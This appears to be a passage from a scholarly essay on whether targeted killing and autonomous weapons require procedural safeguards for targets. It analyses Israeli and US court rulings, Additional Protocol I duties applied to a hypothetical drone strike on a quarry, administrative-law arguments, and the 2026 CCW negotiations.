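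Israel's Supreme Court came closest to the process view in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, *Public Committee Against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel*. It refused to declare the practice always lawful or always unlawful. It classed members of militant groups as civilians, who lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and it imposed four conditions, which Issacharoff and Pildes quote:

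1. The army must have thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activity.
2. It may not attack if a less harmful means is available, such as arrest.
3. After the attack, there must be an independent investigation into whether the army identified the right person and into the circumstances.
4. The harm to innocent civilians nearby must be proportionate.

The court also dealt with people who fight on and off. In a passage that Just Security quotes, the court said the army should not attack a civilian who took part once or now and then and has since broken away, but may attack a militant who is merely resting before the next attack.

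These conditions are demanding, but they require neither notice nor a hearing. The investigation begins after the target is dead, so it can help only his family, injured bystanders and people the army might target later. The second condition does the most for the target, because an arrest leads to a trial. It also departs furthest from the ordinary law of war, which on the usual reading lets soldiers kill enemies they could have captured. The legal scholar Ryan Goodman has argued that the law forbids this when capture would put the attackers at no risk, but others, including Jens David Ohlin, strongly disagree.

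American courts have mostly avoided the question. Anwar al-Aulaqi was an American preacher in Yemen whom officials accused of planning attacks for al-Qaeda. In 2010, his father asked a federal court to forbid the government from killing him unless he posed an imminent threat. Judge John Bates dismissed the case. He held that the father had no standing to sue on behalf of a son who could have gone to court himself, and that the decision to target the son was a political question. Yet Bates found it puzzling that the government needed a judge's approval to tap an American's phone abroad but, by its own account, did not need it to kill him.

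A drone strike killed Anwar al-Aulaqi and Samir Khan, another American, in September 2011. Two weeks later, another strike killed al-Aulaqi's 16-year-old son, Abdulrahman. The families sued for damages, and in 2014 Judge Rosemary Collyer dismissed that case too. She rejected the government's argument that courts could not hear the matter, and found that the complaint stated a plausible due process claim for Anwar. She found no such claim for Khan or Abdulrahman because the government had not targeted them. Anwar's claim still failed because she held that the law gave his family no right to damages from the officials involved.

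Collyer's distinction fits the process view, which gives rights only to people the state picks out. But it is hard to accept as a complete account of what the state owed, because a boy whom nobody had accused of anything had, if anything, a better complaint than a man whom officials had discussed for months. Both cases ended on grounds of standing, the courts' competence to decide political questions, and remedies, so they are weak evidence that al-Aulaqi had no right to any process.

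Attorney General Eric Holder argued that due process need not involve a judge. He said that the government could kill a citizen abroad if the citizen was a senior operational leader of al-Qaeda or an allied force, posed an imminent threat of violence against Americans, and could not feasibly be captured, and if the attack complied with the law of war. Officials would decide for themselves whether these conditions held, so the procedure may be careful but lacks an impartial decider.

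### How naming a target changes the decision

Blank (2023), in *Analyzing the Legality and Effectiveness of US Targeted Killing*, describes targeted killing as the deliberate use of lethal force against designated individuals whom a state knows or believes to threaten its security. The law professors Issacharoff and Pildes argue that designating individuals makes warfare resemble adjudication. In a traditional war, the attacker must determine whether someone is a soldier in the opposing army. When the enemy wears no uniform, the attacker must determine whether this is the person who did a particular thing, which is the kind of question courts exist to settle.

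Issacharoff and Pildes draw their evidence mainly from the Obama administration. John Brennan, the president's counterterrorism adviser, said that the United States did not try to kill every member of al-Qaeda, only those who posed a significant threat. According to a New York Times account that Issacharoff and Pildes cite, more than 100 officials met by secure video every week or so to go through suspects' biographies. A name could take five or six sessions to approve, and officials removed it if the person no longer seemed to pose an imminent threat. No court had ordered these procedures. Issacharoff and Pildes predict that armies will keep building their own court-like procedures and that judges will play a larger part in reviewing them.

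Issacharoff and Pildes do not conclude that targets should get trials. Judges who approved killings in secret, having heard only the government, would remind people of the Star Chamber, an English court notorious for its arbitrary power. They also discuss a proposal based on outlawry, an old English practice. A court would charge the suspect publicly, and if he refused to surrender and answer the charge, he would lose some of the law's protection. This would give him notice and a way to be heard, though surrendering to a foreign government is a considerable risk if the charge is false.

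Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, carries a review that endorses an attempt to get past the choice between human rights law and the law of war. A president who orders a killing without a judge's approval is a murderer under human rights law but may be an unusually careful commander under the law of war. The reviewer calls this a false dichotomy.

Issacharoff and Pildes are right that the *facts* in dispute are often the kind that trials deal with. But they write of "individuating responsibility", which makes a target list sound like a set of verdicts. Officials took names off the list when the threat had passed, whereas a court does not acquit a defendant because he is no longer dangerous. Bail is a closer comparison, because the judge predicts what someone will do if released. Huq's argument that machines are better suited to prediction than to assigning blame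 would then apply, and the comparison with the courts would be a much weaker objection to autonomous weapons.

The comparison with bail fails if officials define "imminent" too broadly. Harold Koh, a State Department lawyer, reportedly argued that a consistent pattern of past violence could count as an imminent threat even if the person was not about to attack. A prediction based almost entirely on past acts is close to a finding of guilt. The closer it is, the stronger the case for letting the person dispute those acts.

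The need for a fair process depends on whether the decision to kill rests on a disputable finding about what a particular person is or does, not on whether that person is named. A weapon that searches for a face, or for men who visit a certain house at night, relies on such a finding, while one that searches for tanks does not. In Pakistan, Obama also approved "signature" strikes on training camps and suspicious compounds, in which nobody needed to know who was inside. If a list of names required some process and a suspicious pattern required none, an army could avoid its duties by knowing less about the people it killed.

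### A fair distribution of risk

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, offer an alternative view in which no one owes the target any process. They assume that combatants have no complaint when the enemy kills them, and they use the ordinary distinction between combatants and non-combatants to decide who is liable, though they say other accounts would also fit their argument. On their view, civilians do have a complaint, because a faulty machine may kill them and they never agreed to the risk. The attacker therefore owes civilians a fair distribution of risk.

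Simpson and Müller think that a weapon, like a bridge, has a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that its builders must achieve given the costs and the dangers. If a bridge's builders achieve it and a once-in-300-years flood still brings the bridge down, nobody is to blame. Depending on what level is morally required for weapons, a robot that killed one civilian for every 100 combatants might be permissible. If so, the civilian's death would be tragic, but nobody would be to blame for it.

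To find the right level, they adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, and a government can reduce the number of deaths in various ways:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Shift risk onto a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
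| Protect half the people completely | none for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million people | 10 |
| Quarter everyone's risk | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Shifting risk onto a minority saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die so that others can be safer. Lenman's principle rules this out. It requires anyone who imposes a risk to take precautions aimed at each person's safety and to be able to justify those precautions to each person. Protecting half the people completely is different because it lowers everyone's risk, though by unequal amounts. It would be unfair only if the government could have cut everyone's risk to a quarter instead.

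Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons to the policy that protects half the people completely. The attacker's soldiers stay at home and face no risk, while enemy civilians face less risk than human soldiers would impose. They therefore require that the weapon endanger civilians less than an all-human force would, and as little as technology allows. Governments thus have a duty to test and license such weapons before anyone uses them.

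This is a clear standard, and it explains why someone may object to a weapon that is only slightly worse than soldiers. But the average risk to civilians can fall while the risk to some of them rises. Suppose that human soldiers would impose a 1 in 1,000 risk of death on each of 100,000 civilians, for 100 expected deaths. A robot that hunts armed pick-up trucks, one of Simpson and Müller's own examples, lowers the risk to 1 in 2,000 for 90,000 civilians but raises it to 1 in 400 for the 10,000 who travel in pick-ups. Expected deaths fall to 70, but the people in pick-ups become two and a half times as likely to die, which Lenman's principle forbids. To follow the principle, a licensing authority would have to check the risk to each identifiable group.

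The comparison with human soldiers also assumes that the amount of fighting stays the same. If robots make attacks cheaper and an army carries out three times as many, each attack could be safer while the war as a whole is more dangerous. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that such weapons might make governments too ready to go to war, but treat this as a separate objection. It seems better to include it in the comparison, because civilians care about their chance of surviving the whole war, not just one strike.

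Simpson and Müller also reply to the charge that killing by robot is disrespectful. Thomas Nagel wrote in 1972 that whatever we intentionally do to a person should be aimed at him as a subject. Simpson and Müller answer that what counts as an insult depends partly on convention. Artillery no longer seems disrespectful, and they expect robots to lose their strangeness in the same way. They may well be right about insults, but people can also get used to being denied something they have a right to, so familiarity with robots would not remove a target's claim to a process, if he has one.

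The licensing scheme is itself a kind of process, in which officials examine a type of weapon before anyone uses it. It resembles the human judgement that Huq found in the design of bail software, because someone considers the risks to everyone in advance without considering the particular person facing the weapon.

### A soldier, a commander, a shopkeeper and a suspect

These views give different answers depending on whom the state wants to kill, and sometimes someone other than the target has the strongest claim to a careful process.

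A uniformed soldier in a trench has almost nothing to gain from a hearing. It would not help him to say that he was drafted last week and has never fired his rifle. His only useful response under the law is to surrender, and he is entitled to have the attacker notice and stop. A weapon that cannot recognise raised hands or a serious wound denies him that protection. If no civilians live near the front, there are few bystanders to consider. The public can reasonably ask whether the army tested the weapon, but has little reason to want a separate ruling on each soldier.

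A named commander at home is also a lawful target if he still holds his command, but he is rarely alone. On May 15, 2026, Israel killed Ezzedin al-Haddad, the head of Hamas's armed wing, by dropping 13 bombs on an apartment and a car that was trying to leave. According to Just Security, the strike also killed his wife, his daughter and several other civilians. Under the Israeli judgment, at least, a commander has a claim to be arrested instead of killed if the army can do so safely. Checking his identity mainly protects people who might be mistaken for him.

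The commander's family and neighbours have the strongest claims in this case. They have done nothing to lose their rights, and they can't speak for themselves without the army giving away its plan. Someone in the planning room should therefore argue for them and have the power to delay the strike. Survivors should be able to get an investigation and compensation. None of this requires a human to decide whether the commander is a proper target, but whoever weighs his military importance against the lives of the people around him has to make a moral judgement.

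The public has a claim too, because it cannot judge a policy whose results are secret. Three organisations that tracked American drone strikes in Pakistan counted zero, three to five, and eleven civilian deaths for roughly the first half of 2013. The American government reportedly presumed that every man of military age in a strike zone was a combatant. A state that counts this way can report very few errors even if its strikes kill many civilian men.

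Suppose a shopkeeper's phone shows 20 calls to a rebel commander. Analysts think he is reporting troop movements. He says he sells the man cigarettes, and his account book would confirm it. Of the four, he has the best claim to the kind of process the objection demands, short of a court hearing, because the decision depends on his conduct, the evidence is ambiguous, and he knows something that could change the result. If soldiers can reach his shop, they should question or arrest him. If they cannot, an official who had no part in drawing up the list should look for innocent explanations before anyone approves an attack. This also benefits other shopkeepers, who get calls from unwelcome customers too.

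Even here, the shopkeeper's claim is to have the innocent explanation found and taken seriously. A human who approved the file in 20 seconds would not satisfy that claim. A machine that searched for the account book and changed its assessment might do better, although it would need to recognise explanations that its designers had not foreseen. On McMahan's account, if the shopkeeper really has been reporting troop movements and no lesser measure would have stopped him, he loses nothing when the army skips a check that would only have confirmed his guilt.

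A suspect in a city at peace has the strongest claims against the state, but these claims arise from policing rather than combat. If he threatens nobody's life, the police must arrest him and a court must try him. If he does, they must warn him where they can and use no more force than the threat requires. Neighbours and passers-by have a claim that the police not endanger them to catch him. The public is entitled to an open investigation of any death because officers act in its name and are themselves bound by the law.

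An autonomous weapon would fit badly into this arrangement. Human Rights Watch argues that it would misread gestures and tone of voice, misjudge how much force to use, and fail to talk a frightened person into giving up. Many of these claims are about what machines can do now or seem likely to do, so better machines could weaken them. A robot also has no life of its own to protect, so it could hold fire where a nervous officer would shoot, if its makers designed it to do so.

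Another Human Rights Watch argument depends less on accuracy. People may not know how to behave in front of an armed machine, which may mistake their fear for a threat. A warning gives people a chance to answer only if they can tell what answer the machine will accept. This is harder in a crowd, where some people may be throwing stones while others are trying to leave. In 2020, the UN Human Rights Committee said that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at an assembly.

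## What the law of war already requires before an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that more than 170 states have joined, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target first. An officer can therefore break the law of war while destroying a lawful target. If she shells a barn without using an available drone to check what is inside, she violates Article 57 even if the barn turns out to hold only enemy ammunition.

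The law of war therefore regulates how people decide on an attack as well as what the attack does. This gives premise 3 of the procedural objection only a little support. The Protocol treats an unlawful attack as a grave breach only if it causes death or serious injury, so the officer would probably not face trial. More importantly, the duty to verify exists to protect civilians, and there were none in the barn. The enemy soldiers who stored their shells there seem to have no grounds for complaint.

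The Protocol applies to wars between states. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined it, though the United States and Israel accept several of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they sign a treaty.

### One planned strike

Two states are at war, and both have joined the Protocol. Rockets from a disused quarry keep hitting a brigade's supply road. A photograph taken yesterday shows three launcher trucks in the quarry, a farm lorry that brings them rockets, and six men in work clothes. A village begins 150 metres away. The brigade commander considers sending four small drones that can circle for 90 minutes and dive on any vehicle that matches a stored description of the launcher, without anyone approving the individual dives.

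The first legal step took place years earlier. Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. (The organisation Article 36 is named after this rule.) For these drones, reviewers would want to know how often the software mistakes a cement mixer for a launcher, and what a drone does when it loses its radio link. Machines can run the tests and simulate thousands of approaches, but the state must reach the conclusion, using officials and methods of its choice. The review covers a type of weapon and its expected uses, so it cannot show that this strike on this quarry is lawful.

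Lawyers disagree about how to review a weapon whose behaviour depends partly on its surroundings. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, concludes that using a weapon would most likely be unlawful if nobody could sufficiently foresee its effects. The study leaves open how reviewers should evaluate unpredictability in advance. It is also unclear when a software update turns an approved weapon into a new one that needs another review.

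Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. The drones would aim at the launchers, not the men, but the commander still has to estimate how many civilians the attack may kill. She can't tell whether the six men are soldiers or farmhands, so she should count all six as civilians.

The article does not specify how much doubt is enough. When the United Kingdom joined the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only when substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that the presumption does not override the duty to protect one's own troops. The US Department of Defense used to deny that customary law contained such a presumption, then added one to its manual in 2023.

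A machine can apply the presumption in a limited sense. Software might estimate a 90% probability that a man is a soldier and not attack because someone set the threshold at 95%. But that person decided how much doubt is tolerable for every case at once. The estimate also covers only the possibilities that the designers considered. If the software sorts people into soldiers and farmhands, it cannot account for the possibility that the six men are prisoners whom the enemy has forced to work.

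Most of the remaining duties are in Article 57, which requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target. The photograph is a day old, so the commander should send a surveillance drone if the brigade has one available. Software may then examine the new pictures, perhaps better than a tired analyst would. Lawyers could disagree about what she has to verify. It may be enough for her to confirm that launchers are still in the quarry and that nothing else there resembles one. On a stricter reading, a human, or failing that the drone itself, must verify each vehicle before the drone dives on it.

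The commander must also choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. This duty can be a reason to use an autonomous weapon. If each drone carries a small charge, while artillery would need 40 much larger shells to destroy the launchers, the drones are the more careful choice. If blowing up an ammunition dump in a nearby forest would gain a similar advantage with less danger to the villagers, she must attack the dump instead of the launchers.

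She must then refrain from the attack if she expects civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A computer can estimate how far the blast will carry and how many people are usually at home at noon, but there is no agreed unit for comparing a launcher with a villager's life. An army could program a ratio, but someone would have to choose it, and Boulanin and colleagues treat it as an open question how far the law permits machines to make such value judgements. An estimate made at noon must also remain sound until half past one, because the drones may strike at any time until then.

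An attacker must give civilians effective advance warning of an attack that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. A machine could send that warning by text message to every phone in the village. But the launchers would drive away as soon as anyone raised the alarm, so the commander may lawfully give no warning. Even if she had to warn the villagers, she would not owe the launcher crews a warning.

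A school bus breaks down beside the quarry at 12:40, when the drones are already circling. Under Article 57, "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The clause does not specify who must do this or to whom the problem must be apparent. The United Kingdom declared in 1998 that the duty extends only to people who have the authority and the practical possibility to stop the attack. An officer watching a video feed has both, but if the enemy is jamming the radio link, nobody does, and the duty applies to no one under the UK's reading.

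On the British reading, jamming would leave nobody with a duty to stop the attack. That is tolerable for an artillery shell, which is in the air for perhaps half a minute, but much harder to accept for drones that search for 90 minutes. A lawyer could argue that by sending them, the commander neglected her general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. The commander could answer that the drones recognise buses and will hold off by themselves. Whether that is good enough depends on whether the law requires the attack to stop or requires a person to be able to stop it.

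| Duty | Whom the rule addresses | What a machine could do | What lawyers dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review a new weapon (Art. 36) | The state | Run tests and simulations | How much unpredictability is acceptable; when an update requires a new review |
| Presume civilian status in doubt (Art. 50) | Nobody by name | Hold back below a set level of confidence | How much doubt is enough |
| Verify the target (Art. 57) | Those who plan or decide | Watch the site and classify vehicles | Whether someone must verify each vehicle or only the class and the area |
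| Choose means and targets (Art. 57) | Mostly those who plan or decide | Compare predicted damage | What is feasible |
| Refrain from excessive harm (Art. 57) | Those who plan or decide | Estimate civilian deaths | Whether a machine may apply the value judgement |
| Warn civilians (Art. 57) | Nobody by name | Send the warning | When surprise excuses silence |
| Cancel or suspend (Art. 57) | Nobody by name | Detect a change and hold off | Whether a person must be able to intervene |

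### Whether the law requires human judgement or only lawful effects

Boulanin and colleagues trace many of these disputes to a disagreement about whether the law of war regulates only effects or also requires human beings to make certain evaluations. On the first view, an army may use any combination of people and machines, as long as neither the expected nor the actual effects are unlawful. On the second, an army that skips the required human evaluations breaks the law even if nothing goes wrong. They find no general answer in the law of war to how much human involvement it requires.

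The barn example shows that the first view needs some care. An officer who omits a feasible check breaches Article 57 whatever happens next, so compliance cannot depend only on actual results. But someone who holds the effects view can say that the check matters because it lowers the *expected* harm, and that a machine that lowers it further would better serve the rule's purpose. The law of war would then contain a good deal of procedure, all of it valuable only as a means of reducing harm.

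Those who hold the other view can point to the words "those who plan or decide", which plainly mean people. These words require a person to decide on the attack, but whether a person must also decide on each target depends on how much counts as one attack. If the whole 90-minute mission is a single attack, the commander decided on it at noon. If each dive is a separate attack, there may be four attacks that no person decided on. The Protocol defines attacks only as acts of violence against the adversary, which fits either reading.

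The law of war limits how much an army can include in a single attack. Article 51 forbids a bombardment that treats several clearly separate military targets in a town or village as one. By analogy, a commander could not send a drone to hunt across a city for three days and call that one decision. It seems reasonable, though, to call a mission against three launchers in one quarry a single attack.

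### War as administrative action

A more ambitious argument for human judgement comes from outside the law of war. Lieblich and Benvenisti (2014), in *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, apply the law that governs public officials. Two years later they developed the argument in a chapter whose subtitle declares such weapons unlawful, *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (2016). Many people feel that machines should not decide to kill, they write there, but the debate between those who judge by results and those who do not has done a poor job of explaining why. Their argument runs as follows:

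1. Advanced armies now mostly fight armed groups that are accountable to nobody, among unprotected civilians in failing states, and these wars have no clear limits in space or time.
2. An army in this position exercises power over individuals as an executive agency does, so its use of force is a form of administrative action.
3. Officials who take administrative action that affects basic rights must exercise discretion before they act, and must respect the right to due process.
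4. A computer system cannot exercise discretion. Its "decisions" follow from choices that people made in advance.
5. A state therefore breaches its duties when it transfers such decisions to an autonomous weapon.

Lieblich and Benvenisti give the procedural objection its strongest legal form. They rely on duties that courts already enforce against officials. A minister who never considers a case breaches those duties even if the outcome is right. Asaro, by contrast, relied on a claim about what justice is and had little to offer anyone who doubted it. Lieblich and Benvenisti also avoid the weakest part of the comparison with sentencing, because they compare the army with an agency rather than a court.

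The first two steps are less secure than in 2014. Lieblich and Benvenisti expected that armies would use autonomous weapons against non-state groups in virtually all cases. Since 2022, Russia and Ukraine have fought a war between states in which drones are central, and RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that Ukrainian operators increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of piloting each one. A Russian soldier in a trench is not subject to Ukrainian administration in any ordinary sense. The argument fits much better where an army controls and patrols a territory for years, deciding who may pass and who looks dangerous. An army in that position claims authority over the people it may kill, and the argument from the suspended students was also strongest there.

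Administrative law also gives officials more room to decide in advance than the third and fourth steps suggest. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a British ministry with the power to award investment grants had a rule against funding items that cost less than £25 each. It therefore refused British Oxygen a grant for gas cylinders, on which the company had spent over £4 million at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, holding that a public body may follow its own rule if it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

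In the quarry case, this principle would let the commander fix her rule at noon, but she may not make herself unable to respond when something new comes up, such as the school bus. So the principle counts against drones that nobody can recall, and perhaps against sending any drone where jamming is likely. It does not require her to approve each dive. Lieblich and Benvenisti could insist on more when a decision takes a life than when it refuses a grant, but they would need a reason that ordinary administrative law does not provide.

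The claim that a computer cannot exercise discretion is also weaker than it once was, since software can now weigh considerations that nobody listed for it beforehand. Lieblich and Benvenisti have a fallback argument that an official to whom the law gives a power generally may not hand it to someone else without permission, however capable that person is. The question then becomes whether the delegation is authorised, and a legislature could authorise it.

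### Orders and the soldier who refuses

Another reply is that, even if war is administrative action, soldiers do not exercise the discretion in question. It is based on the philosopher Joseph Raz's description of orders as exclusionary reasons. We ordinarily weigh a reason to do something against the reasons for doing something else. An order, such as a sergeant telling a private to hold a bridge, is also a reason not to act on some of those other reasons. If orders exist to relieve soldiers of discretion, a lack of discretion cannot distinguish an autonomous weapon from a soldier.

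Criminal law seems to support this. Soldiers who commit a crime under orders may have a defence unless the order was manifestly unlawful. A private only has to notice when an order is outrageous. He doesn't have to ask, as a court reviewing an agency would, whether his commander consulted the right people or gave proper weight to each interest. Armies also have lawyers examine orders before anyone carries them out. If discretion were the whole difference between soldiers and machines, that difference should disappear once lawyers had cleared every order. On this reply, the difference is one of emotion, and it seems to remain because a soldier may still be horrified by an order the lawyers approved and refuse to carry it out.

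Refusing an unlawful order can save lives, as an Israeli case shows. In October 1956, border police were told to shoot villagers who broke a curfew, including people on their way home from work who had not heard of it. At Kafr Qasim they killed nearly 50 people. Some officers in other villages had similar orders but let people go home. The judge who convicted several of the killers wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying over it, and that the eye and the heart recognise its illegality without help from law books.

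The reply refutes the claim that every soldier must exercise administrative discretion all the time, but it is less convincing about what soldiers may ignore. A defence in criminal law shows that a soldier shouldn't be punished, but he may still have had a duty to think. Orders also exclude only some reasons from a soldier's consideration. A gunner who sees the school bus arrive, and who has the authority to hold fire, must hold fire under Article 57 even though his orders were lawful when he received them. The person who carries out the attack therefore keeps some discretion, though much less than Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument requires.

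The reply also leaves the commander's discretion in place, because someone has to decide what to order. Lieblich and Benvenisti could place their duty to exercise discretion higher up the chain of command, on the officer who orders an attack. But an officer who carefully decides to launch the drones would fulfill that duty, much as she would by carefully deciding to send a platoon.

The platoon would add the chance that somebody refuses. This resembles the discretion to hold fire and has the same difficulty. If refusal matters because it prevents massacres, an army has to compare the massacres that refusal prevents with those that frightened or vengeful soldiers commit without orders. Soldiers could well be the better choice when a government intends to do wrong, since a machine would have carried out the curfew order in every village. That is a reason to fear the government's power, but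 it does not show that a weapon wrongs an enemy soldier whom any conscientious person would have agreed to attack.

### Mines and planned artillery fire

Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument can be tested on weapons armies already use. An officer might order her gunners at 8 p.m. to shell a crossroads at 4 a.m. The gunners follow a timetable and never see the target. Such attacks would be unlawful if officials had to exercise discretion at the moment of killing, but lawyers generally accept them as long as the officer's information is still good at 4 a.m. and she can cancel if it changes. Lieblich and Benvenisti can accept them too, if they allow discretion to last for some hours after the officer exercises it. They would then have to explain why it could not last for a 90-minute drone mission.

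Mines are a harder case for Lieblich and Benvenisti, because once soldiers have buried an anti-vehicle mine, nobody decides who drives over it. Heller used mines to argue that people don't really object to killing without individual decisions. His opponents could answer that mines are wrong too, but that answer helps Lieblich and Benvenisti less, because their claim is about existing law. States have negotiated treaties on mines for over a century, and those treaties would make little sense if every weapon that strikes without a final human decision were already illegal.

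The treaties do address the loss of human control over when a mine explodes, by limiting how long mines can work and where they may be laid. A 1907 convention allows navies to lay free-floating contact mines only if the mines become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid them. A 1996 protocol allows some anti-personnel mines outside marked and guarded areas, but no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Most states have since banned anti-personnel mines altogether, mainly because of the harm they do to civilians.

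Autonomous weapons give them more reason to do so. An officer who shells a crossroads knows where and when the shells will land. Boulanin and colleagues point out that someone who uses an autonomous weapon may not know the exact target, place, time or circumstances of the attack. The more of these she leaves open, the less her earlier decision covers what eventually happens. Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument is most persuasive in this weaker form, as a case for narrow missions that people can call off.

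### What governments agreed in September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons whose effects are excessive or indiscriminate. On September 4, 2026, the treaty's expert group adopted by consensus a set of elements for a future instrument. The elements are not legally binding, but they indicate how much human involvement governments with opposing views were willing to call necessary.

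Robert in den Bosch, the group's Dutch chair, says in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, that the elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and specify how people exercise both. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) likewise reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgement to ensure compliance.

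This wording leaves the dispute about effects and judgement open. Those who think the law regulates only effects can read it as requiring human judgement where a weapon would otherwise break the rules, while those who think the law requires human evaluations can say that an attack without them does not comply. The group may have been able to agree on the wording partly because both sides can accept it.

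The earlier draft was more demanding. Human Rights Watch says the final version dropped references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. According to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day and also removed a provision that would have required humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack. That provision came closest in the draft to requiring a human decision about each target, although its value would have depended on how thorough the review had to be. Its removal shows that governments could not agree on such a duty, but not that they agreed none exists.

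Türkiye explained its reading of the report before the group adopted it. According to a United Nations transcript of the final day, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate added that one paragraph allows autonomous functions within limits that a human authorised beforehand. Türkiye joined the consensus on that understanding, though other governments may not share it. Lieblich and Benvenisti's duty, at least in its strict form, is incompatible with Türkiye's reading.

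In the same transcript, the chair clarified what the group meant by an autonomous weapon by distinguishing a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation that officers have identified, from a category within which the system itself selects what to attack. If the commander sends the drones after the three launchers her staff have identified in the quarry, she has chosen a specific group, but if she sends them after any launcher they find, she has chosen a category and the drones remain within the definition. The group gave this distinction legal weight, but only for determining which weapons the elements cover.

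### The Red Cross, the United States and Russia

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted even stricter rules than the earlier draft contained. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. Other autonomous weapons would be allowed only against objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. In the quarry, the drones could attack the launchers but not the six men, even if all six were soldiers. They could not attack the farm lorry either, because it is a target only while it carries rockets. The ICRC gives the similar example of a bus that transports soldiers but has returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

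The ICRC's reasons for protecting people from autonomous weapons are mostly about consequences. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon could attack people without a significant risk of unlawfully hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects these weapons to spread to police forces and criminals. These are good reasons today, and they would support a flat ban even if some future weapon were very accurate, because soldiers and inspectors can follow a simple rule more easily than a test of each weapon's performance. But they do not show that an accurate weapon would wrong the soldier it killed.

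ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the United States and Russia both oppose new binding rules and argue that existing law is enough. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions and that these weapons could have considerable advantages under the law of war. It accepted that human control is an important part of compliance, but said that each state should decide what form the control takes. If states can define the duty for themselves, it gives very little protection to anyone on the other side.

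The United States has had its own rule since 2012, a Pentagon directive requiring that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though Lieblich and Benvenisti noted that senior officials could approve exceptions. The directive's future is uncertain. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a Pentagon memo from January apparently removed the requirement. IANS reports that the current version, from 2023, still requires human judgment, but that President Trump ordered a revision in June and the Pentagon had not released it by late September.

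The CCW's members met again in November 2026 for their five-yearly Review Conference and, on November 21, gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument. A News reports that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, and that a binding protocol remains possible. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), nearly 100 countries had pushed for a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. The group could restore the provision for human review of targets that two governments removed in September, but it must work by consensus, so either government can block this.

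## Applying court safeguards to a targeting decision

Governments could not agree in September 2026 that a person must review each target a machine identifies. Critics who compare targeting with court decisions want much more than that, because a defendant gets notice, a hearing, an impartial decider, reasons, an appeal and a verdict based on evidence about him. Some of these safeguards have a counterpart in targeting, and some have almost none. If nobody in combat gets a safeguard, its absence can't be a reason to object to machines alone, though it may be a reason to object to war.

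### Notice and warnings

In court, notice tells people what the state intends to do to them and why, early enough for them to prepare an answer. The closest equivalent in targeting is the duty to warn before an attack, but that duty protects civilians. An army may ambush enemy soldiers or bomb them in their sleep. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher write in their 2013 article *Out of the loop* that the law of armed conflict has never been about ensuring a "fair fight". An enemy soldier therefore has no right to notice, whether the attacker is a rifleman or a machine.

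When the law requires a warning, a drone with a loudspeaker may be better placed to give it than a pilot at 5,000 metres.

A general warning still tells people less than individual notice would, because they learn that something nearby is about to be hit, but not that they are on a list, or why. A leaflet telling residents to leave town would not give the shopkeeper who sells cigarettes to a rebel commander a chance to produce his account book in his defense. He needs the kind of notice courts give, but the army has an obvious reason to refuse it, because a guilty man would run. That reason is no stronger or weaker if a program, rather than an analyst, put him on the list.

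### Surrender as a form of hearing

A hearing lets people raise a fact that may change the result, and so does surrender. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacking someone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. An enemy who raises his hands gives the attacker new information that the attacker must act on. Surrender is therefore a firmer basis for a claim than the hope of mercy, because a soldier is free to refuse mercy.

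This hearing is narrow, however. The soldier cannot dispute that he was a proper target, so he is closer to a defendant who pleads guilty than to one who offers a defence. He also has to know that an attack is coming. The shopkeeper would be just as safe with his hands up, but he has no reason to raise them while serving customers.

Human soldiers offer this safeguard unevenly. An infantryman clearing a trench can see raised hands, but a gunner 20 kilometres away can't, and lawyers do not consider artillery unlawful for that reason.

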